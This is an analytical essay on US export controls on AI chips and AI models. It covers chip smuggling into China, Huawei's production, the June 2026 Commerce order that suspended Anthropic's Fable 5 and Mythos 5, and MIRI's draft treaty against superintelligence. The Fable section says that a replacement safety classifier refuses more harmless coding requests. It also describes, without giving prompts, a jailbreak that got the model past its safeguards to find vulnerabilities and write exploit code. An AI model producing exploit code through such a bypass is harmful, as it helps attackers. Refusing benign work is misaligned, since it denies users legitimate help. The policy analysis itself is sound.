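ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal purchases, because the sellers publish their accounts. In a companion article, Nick Corvino estimated the total from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared their work only after finishing. Even so, ChinaTalk claims little more than that the total has the right order of magnitude.

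Other estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent, partly because they count different things. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent and falling at the end of 2025, excluding all smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production data, attributed about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 to China and 72 percent to the United States as of October 2026. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch AI estimate of 15 percent for China and 70 percent for the United States. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, among other sources, gives American firms 96 percent, but that figure refers to the companies that designed the chips and is a poor guide to who uses them.

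### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI compute in China.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China using evidence from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it collected indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. It reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is largely a guess, with a central value of about 25 percent, influenced by research on tax evasion, and a range of 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median of about 530,000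 H100-equivalents. For the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gives about 700,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) earlier estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. It relied partly on 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. A single case can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI reports that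 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Even after an investigation, it is unclear whether Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, diverted chips to China. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, more than a third of all the alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list. They may have gone to China or elsewhere, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

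Commerce Department agents spent months on the Megaspeed case. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List the following month, about a year after the Justice Department took over the case.

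Rented compute is harder still to estimate, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk added up the known clusters that serve Chinese companies, many of them in Southeast Asia, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is roughly what would remain of the key American cloud providers' 16 million or so after American AI labs had rented their share.

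The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it would. The chips in a training run must exchange data very quickly, but they can do that inside one building in Malaysia while the engineers work from Shanghai. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a greater obstacle. BIS considered the danger of remote training real enough to bring large rented clusters under its licence rules in November 2026.

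### What Huawei can make

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to estimates that Epoch AI updated in September 2026. Nvidia's figures are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, it is only 6 percent. By May, Washington had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export to China. If delivered, they would have provided at least as much rated computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year.

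Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of three to five Ascends in inference and eight to ten in training large models.

Epoch AI based its production figure on how many chips Huawei's memory supply would support. Chinese factories made very little high-bandwidth memory at the start of 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascends, about 750,000 use slower memory that China can make in volume. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the American controls of December 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. The remaining 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

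### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers often complain that they have too little compute. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and named compute as the main constraint. Matt Pottinger, a former White House official who favours strict controls, cited these remarks in congressional testimony, according to Khawam. Pottinger also quoted another Chinese scientist as saying that the gap with the United States "might even be widening".

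DeepSeek has had trouble with domestic chips. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In July 2026, a transcript leaked from a private meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to Cunningham, Liang said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham calculates that this would be enough to serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later stage of training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for the more compute-intensive first stage.

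Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. To check whether this was plausible, Cunningham used a standard approximation for training compute: six times the number of active weights times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about two and a half times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. At the efficiency Huawei has reported elsewhere, 50,000 of its older Ascend chips could do that much computation in about 33 days.

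The claim is therefore feasible, but no outsider has verified it, and LongCat performs well below the frontier. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive went further in 2025 and said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. All these speakers have interests. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to get more chips from Beijing, and Huawei may overstate progress to sell its chips. DeepSeek's failed R2 run is better evidence than either kind of statement, because the company had strong reasons to make it work.

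### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how much compute China would have had without them. It would surely have had more. Khawam reports that Chinese firms have expressed demand for millions of American chips. But some of the gap in compute would exist even under free trade, because Chinese firms have less money than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

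The controls also came in stages, and Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each one. According to ChinaTalk, they acquired around 200,000 of Nvidia's A100s before October 2022, about 240,000 of the slightly weakened replacements in the following year, and 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban. Huawei's suppliers and other Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the December 2024 rules took effect. A control's full effect therefore appears a year or two after Washington imposes it, and by then the policy has often changed.

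A fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales is a poor measure of what American controls did, because Beijing also discouraged companies from buying the H20, even after Washington allowed sales again. The Institute for Progress recounts that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by March 2026, when it reportedly halted production to wait for Chinese import approval. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

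Better algorithms also hide the effect of the chip controls. Training LongCat would have taken 33 times as much compute if it had used all its weights for every token. The chip shortage gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to find such savings, but American companies can use the same methods on larger clusters.

Another way to save compute is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It gets some of the benefit of training that another company paid for. Chip controls cannot prevent this because the answers are text sent over the internet. Distillation probably makes some models look closer to the frontier than their developers' own compute would allow, but outsiders can rarely tell by how much. It is more useful for keeping up than for taking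 the lead, because it needs a better model to copy.

For these reasons, the lag of Chinese models is an unreliable measure of the controls. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the lag at only three to six months, even though it estimates that America has five times China's compute. It explains that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, and that the lag depends on how much compute goes to a single project. A Chinese developer can therefore stay fairly close by giving most of its chips to one important model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the controls would instead limit how many frontier companies China can support, how many models they can train at once and how many users they can serve.

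### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Chinese purchases give some support to David Sacks's argument that export controls help fund Huawei's research. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Beijing pushed data centres to buy domestic ones. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic suppliers will take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026. It also reports that China's AI sector has sped up work on a domestic supply chain despite the restrictions, and that Beijing has encouraged the use of domestic chips. Some of the shift may therefore be due to Beijing's policy rather than Washington's.

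Demand for Chinese chips is bringing money to the companies that make them. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading, according to Cunningham. Huawei's software may also improve now that Chinese labs can find faults in it, as leading AI companies did for Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers this possible but says the process has barely begun.

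The reply is that extra demand does little for Huawei's output, because the company already has more orders than it can fill. It lacks equipment. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names the controls on chipmaking machines as one of two main bottlenecks, along with poor software. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million at TSMC. Epoch AI thinks Chinese replacements for the machines will probably not arrive until after 2030.

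Production figures for 2025 and 2026 fit the reply better. The number of Ascends nearly doubled, but about a third of the 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, so the increase overstates China's progress towards self-sufficiency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested a generous forecast in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It described the 2025 figure as double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000 chips that year, so the sceptics had underestimated its production by half. Their conclusion still holds, because even in the generous forecast the total computing power of Huawei's chips falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, as Nvidia's output grows faster.

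The 90 percent figure is consistent with this. Nvidia has mostly left the Chinese market, so Huawei and its Chinese competitors can win nearly all of it and still make too few chips to meet demand. Selling China more Nvidia chips would probably not deprive Huawei of customers, since Beijing has reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imports.

The argument about self-sufficiency may prove stronger in the long run. China is expanding its memory production quickly, and Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than four times all the compute China had at the end of 2025. The equipment controls are also looser than the word "bottleneck" suggests, since much equipment for making older chips remains legal to sell. The three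 largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, according to *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*.

### What the controls do about superintelligence

Banning chip exports to China does not delay a superintelligence built in the United States, and it can free factory capacity for American developers. The Institute for Progress reports that when Nvidia halted H200 production for China in early 2026, it used that capacity to meet American demand for its next generation of chips.

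The controls could still matter if America decided to stop, because they affect how long China would need to catch up. Suppose China has one fifth as much compute as America, and better algorithms triple the useful work that a given amount of compute can do every year. Suppose also that both countries have the same algorithms and devote the same share of their compute to their best model, and that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

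If the American frontier stops advancing and China gets no more chips, China's effective compute still triples every year. At that rate, China closes a fivefold gap in ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.46 years, or about 18 months.

China would probably get more chips during that time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If China's compute grew at that rate, its effective compute would grow by a factor of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 a year, and China would catch up in about ten months. If its compute grew by only a third a year, which is roughly what Huawei's 2026 output would add to ChinaTalk's total, catching up would take about 14 months. Strict enforcement during an American pause might therefore delay China by four to eight months.

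If the American frontier keeps moving and compute grows 2.5 times a year in both countries, China always has one fifth of America's effective compute and reaches each American milestone about ten months late. If the controls hold China's compute growth to a third a year while America's continues at 2.5 times, the delay lengthens by about four months every year. This is a good result for anyone who wants America to stay ahead, but if America builds superintelligence soon, it delays a Chinese superintelligence by a year or two at most.

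Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives a similar result, about 14 months when both frontiers are moving. For a fivefold advantage, it gives a longer lead than the three to six months that AI Futures Project estimates. Distillation and a greater concentration of Chinese compute would both shorten the lead.

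China could make up much of its compute disadvantage by pooling its chips. Google, the largest owner, had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Beijing could combine all of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk counts, the Chinese project would have more than half as much compute as Google and, on the same assumptions, would need only about six months to match Google's frontier if that frontier were frozen. Pooling everything is unrealistic, since many of the chips are abroad or already serving customers, and different makers' chips work badly together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site.

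The threefold rate is also an assumption, and a pause could raise or lower it. Chinese developers learn from American research, so progress might slow if American companies stopped publishing or doing research. It would speed up if AI systems took over more of the research. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, China would make up a fivefold deficit in about eight months, even if it got no more chips.

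The controls account for only part of the deficit. If Chinese companies had been free to buy chips but could afford only half as much compute as American ones, the controls would be responsible for the drop from one half to one fifth, a factor of 2.5. That factor corresponds to about ten months if neither country adds chips, and to between five and six months if both keep building.

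## Export controls on AI models themselves

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its newest models, without a licence. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order took effect immediately and affected users worldwide, but it did not prohibit Anthropic from training a stronger model.

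### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack.

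Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

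Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models to foreign nationals and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the controls were necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release but would now have needed an American licence to use the model.

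Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

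By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before release.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

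*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's side as David Sacks gave it after leaving the White House. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

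Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company later tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for open-weight models.

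Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of revenue at stake, but the government published no evidence against them. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the tests are right, anyone who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have done the same work with a model that stayed online.

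A better argument for the order is that it guards against future jailbreaks. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A government could reasonably want such a model off the market until the safeguards improve. But the same reasoning would apply to other companies' models of similar ability, and Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict those.

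Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes the opposite view, that Anthropic had advertised its model as too dangerous for general release and the government had believed it. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme hawkishness. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from the best American models.

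### Is using a model an export?

Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which it had also used to ban H20 sales to China in April 2025. Such a letter is usually sent privately, binds only the company that receives it, and takes effect immediately without public comment. Commerce has often used these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the letters as an existing tool but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

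Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two legal powers. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and Lutnick used it to cover every foreigner. The other lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had met the same law's requirements for interagency review and public notice. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what evidence would persuade him to lift the order.

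Commerce's authority depends on what it is controlling, and its case is strongest for a model's weights, because a foreign government that had them could run its own copy. The deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, with an exception for permanent residents. An AI company might therefore need a licence before letting a Canadian engineer on a work visa handle a controlled model's weights.

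The AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. Holland & Knight report that this control ended with the rest of the rule in November 2026. Even if it were still in force, a control on weights would not reach ordinary users of Fable, who send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get back answers without receiving the weights.

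A model's answers could be controlled technology. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. This could justify blocking particular answers, but the June letter applied to the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

To justify the whole order, Commerce had to treat access to the model as an export. But the BIS advice that had long allowed companies to rent out computing power also covered remote use of software, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability through access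 alone. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that, by the same logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a release. That seems the more natural reading of the existing rules, though distillation may well deserve its own rule.

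Congress could give Commerce the power to license remote access to covered equipment through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes this power as applying when use of the equipment could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The act was still not law in late November, and it is not among the three measures that Eastland lists as going into the defence bill. Mayer Brown takes the act as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

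On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The court might have settled the matter, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left Legion with little relief to seek.

### Published models and free speech

Export regulations generally do not apply to published software and information, so they largely stop covering a model's weights once a developer posts them for anyone to download. BIS could therefore order Anthropic to lock foreigners out of Fable but could do little about an open-weight model with the same abilities. The four House members asked whether open-weight models had the capability that worried the department. Anthropic's tests suggest that some did, at least for the work in Amazon's report.

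Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable might also qualify for the exemption because Anthropic had distributed it so widely. This looks doubtful, because although Anthropic says it deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, none of them could download a copy.

The exemption frees a company from the control if it publishes its weights, even though it then loses the ability to monitor users, block dangerous requests and obey an order to stop. Since the exemption is a regulation, BIS could try to narrow it and require a licence before a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model. That would probably lead to a fight over the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

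The precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion over what he could publish, set no firm deadlines and did not provide for proper court review. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. A different appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

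EFF argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. The comparison is imperfect because people can read source code, but even the engineers who train a model cannot read its weights. The 1999 panel also stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. A court could decide that weights are more like a machine than a text.

The panel's objection to unchecked discretion applies better to the June order. Lutnick gave no reasons in his first letter, and his second let him change the list of approved users whenever he liked. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process. A licensing law with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would be easier to defend in court than a private letter.

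The government could also lose in court because of its motives. EFF argues that the Pentagon imposed its sanctions to punish Anthropic for its public refusal, and a court blocked those sanctions with a preliminary injunction. If a judge found that an export order was similar retaliation, the order could be unconstitutional even if weights don't count as speech.

Economic sanctions would not easily avoid these limits either. The Treasury already uses them to block the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but the law that authorizes them forbids controls on "informational materials". Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers are such materials.

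### Foreign users, release dates and training

The June order kept Fable and Mythos from Americans as well as foreigners. An AI company that could reliably check nationality could cut off only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig warns that such checks would also burden customers, because a firm's internal software may send requests to a model on behalf of employees anywhere. For someone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China, a control aimed at Chinese users makes more sense than one that also shuts out allies. It could hinder distillation and some cyberattacks, but it would deny China little if Chinese developers had comparable models.

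An export order can also delay a release, particularly if the developer sells worldwide and cannot separate American users from foreign ones. A developer prepared to sell only to verified Americans would have less to fear. The threat of an order may matter more than the order itself. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the June letter, the White House had chosen voluntary testing of frontier models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI released its next models, identified as GPT-5.6 in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. No export rule required this, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's product and had good reason to agree.

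A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and keeps the weights there exports nothing, so export controls don't restrict the training. Under the June order, Anthropic's American employees could still have used Mythos 5 to help build its successor. The recursive self-improvement that worries MIRI and Amodei can happen inside a company before it releases anything. An order that cuts off customers might even speed up that process, because the company could use the chips that had served them for research and training.

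Such an order can slow development indirectly, mostly through its effect on staff. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's newest models for two weeks. Rozenshtein argues that a lasting control on weights would make it very difficult for American AI companies to employ the foreign researchers they depend on. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. If they did, the order would slow frontier AI development in the US but help it in China. Investors might also put less money into training if Commerce could stop the sale of the resulting model overnight.

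Ball speculated that people who fear human extinction from AI might welcome the order for slowing AI development. The Commerce Secretary can end any such slowdown with another letter, as Lutnick did on 30 June, so a lasting limit on American training would need domestic law. Kasanmascheff reports that two House members, one from each party, have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal minimum safeguards for powerful models.

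## What an agreement against superintelligence would prohibit

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the fullest draft of an agreement against superintelligence, written for MIRI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the estimated compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Unlike an export control, it would bind American companies training models in the United States. Scher and colleagues call the draft's numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise, and they leave many details to annexes.

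The draft defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a finished system for that ability, so the draft forbids steps that might lead to one. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the other parties may assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, without having to prove its intent.

### The limits on training

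Anyone could carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would first have to show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, a new international agency, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors could refuse, so if Germany joined, a university in Munich would need permission from both countries to train a 10²³ FLOP model. The developer could use only methods on the agency's approved list, and the agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, though the agency could exempt work it considered safe, such as training models for self-driving cars or medicine.

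Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models were already over the cap as of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They deliberately set the cap lower than that because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more out of each operation. People could keep using existing models, many of which have published weights, but the draft would limit post-training (further training of a finished model) to 10²³ FLOP so that developers couldn't turn an old model into a much stronger one.

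American export rules allow far more computation than MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, a foreign data centre can rent a Chinese company the equivalent of about 758 H100s without a licence. At half their peak speed, those chips would reach the cap in about a month. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap.

### Why sixteen chips

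A cap on training is of little use if developers can hide the chips they train on. The draft would therefore give governments 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor its use. The limit comes from how long a hidden cluster of that size would need to do forbidden work. Sixteen H100s at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, running at half their peak, perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

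- 10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks
- 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

Somebody with sixteen hidden chips would thus need about two weeks to complete a run that they should have reported, and four years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues estimate half these times, about one week and about two years, because they assume 8-bit training, which doubles the chip's speed. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so switching formats doesn't allow a developer a larger run.

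A determined government could wait two years, and a cheat could combine several small clusters. Sixteen clusters of sixteen chips each, working together without losing efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ operations in three months even at the slower speed. The draft treats chips that share a workload as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be a violation, though inspectors might miss it. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

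A second limit applies to memory. On processing speed alone, sixteen H100s equal 106 of the H20s that Nvidia designed for China. But an H20 has more memory than an H100, so fewer than sixteen H20s would reach the memory limit.

This would affect few individuals, since few own half a million dollars' worth of chips, but it might affect universities. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lab with a somewhat larger cluster would still own its chips, but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

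### Why the draft also restricts research

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed cap on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of threefold improvement a year, and the table applies that rate to both limits. Its last column gives the limit on unmonitored clusters that would offer as much protection as the sixteen-H100 limit did at the start.

| Years of progress | A 10²⁴ run does what this run did at the start | Equally safe cluster, in H100s |
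|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 |

After three years, a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement began. According to MIRI, only about 30 models had passed even 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, and the first was GPT-4. The last column shows a bigger problem for inspectors. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so in roughly four years inspectors would have to worry about home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

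Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If somebody published an equally large improvement the day after the agreement took effect, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what had required 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP the day before, more than DeepSeek-R1 took. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute still.

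The threefold rate may not hold under an agreement. Researchers achieved it while their supply of compute was growing quickly, and they need compute to test their ideas, so a cap on training would probably slow them down. The parties could also leave research unrestricted and lower the cap each year. At the historical rate, though, the cap would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen hidden chips could then complete any legal run within two weeks. Lowering the cap would therefore work for a few years at most. If the aim is to halt progress for decades, I think the agreement must restrict research as well.

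The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, better ways of making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

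The agreement would considerably restrict scientific freedom. A method that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model on less data may also work for a general model, and a committee would have to decide whether the inventor could publish it. Efficient chips would be restricted because they are easier to hide, which would hold back work that could cut AI's electricity use. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

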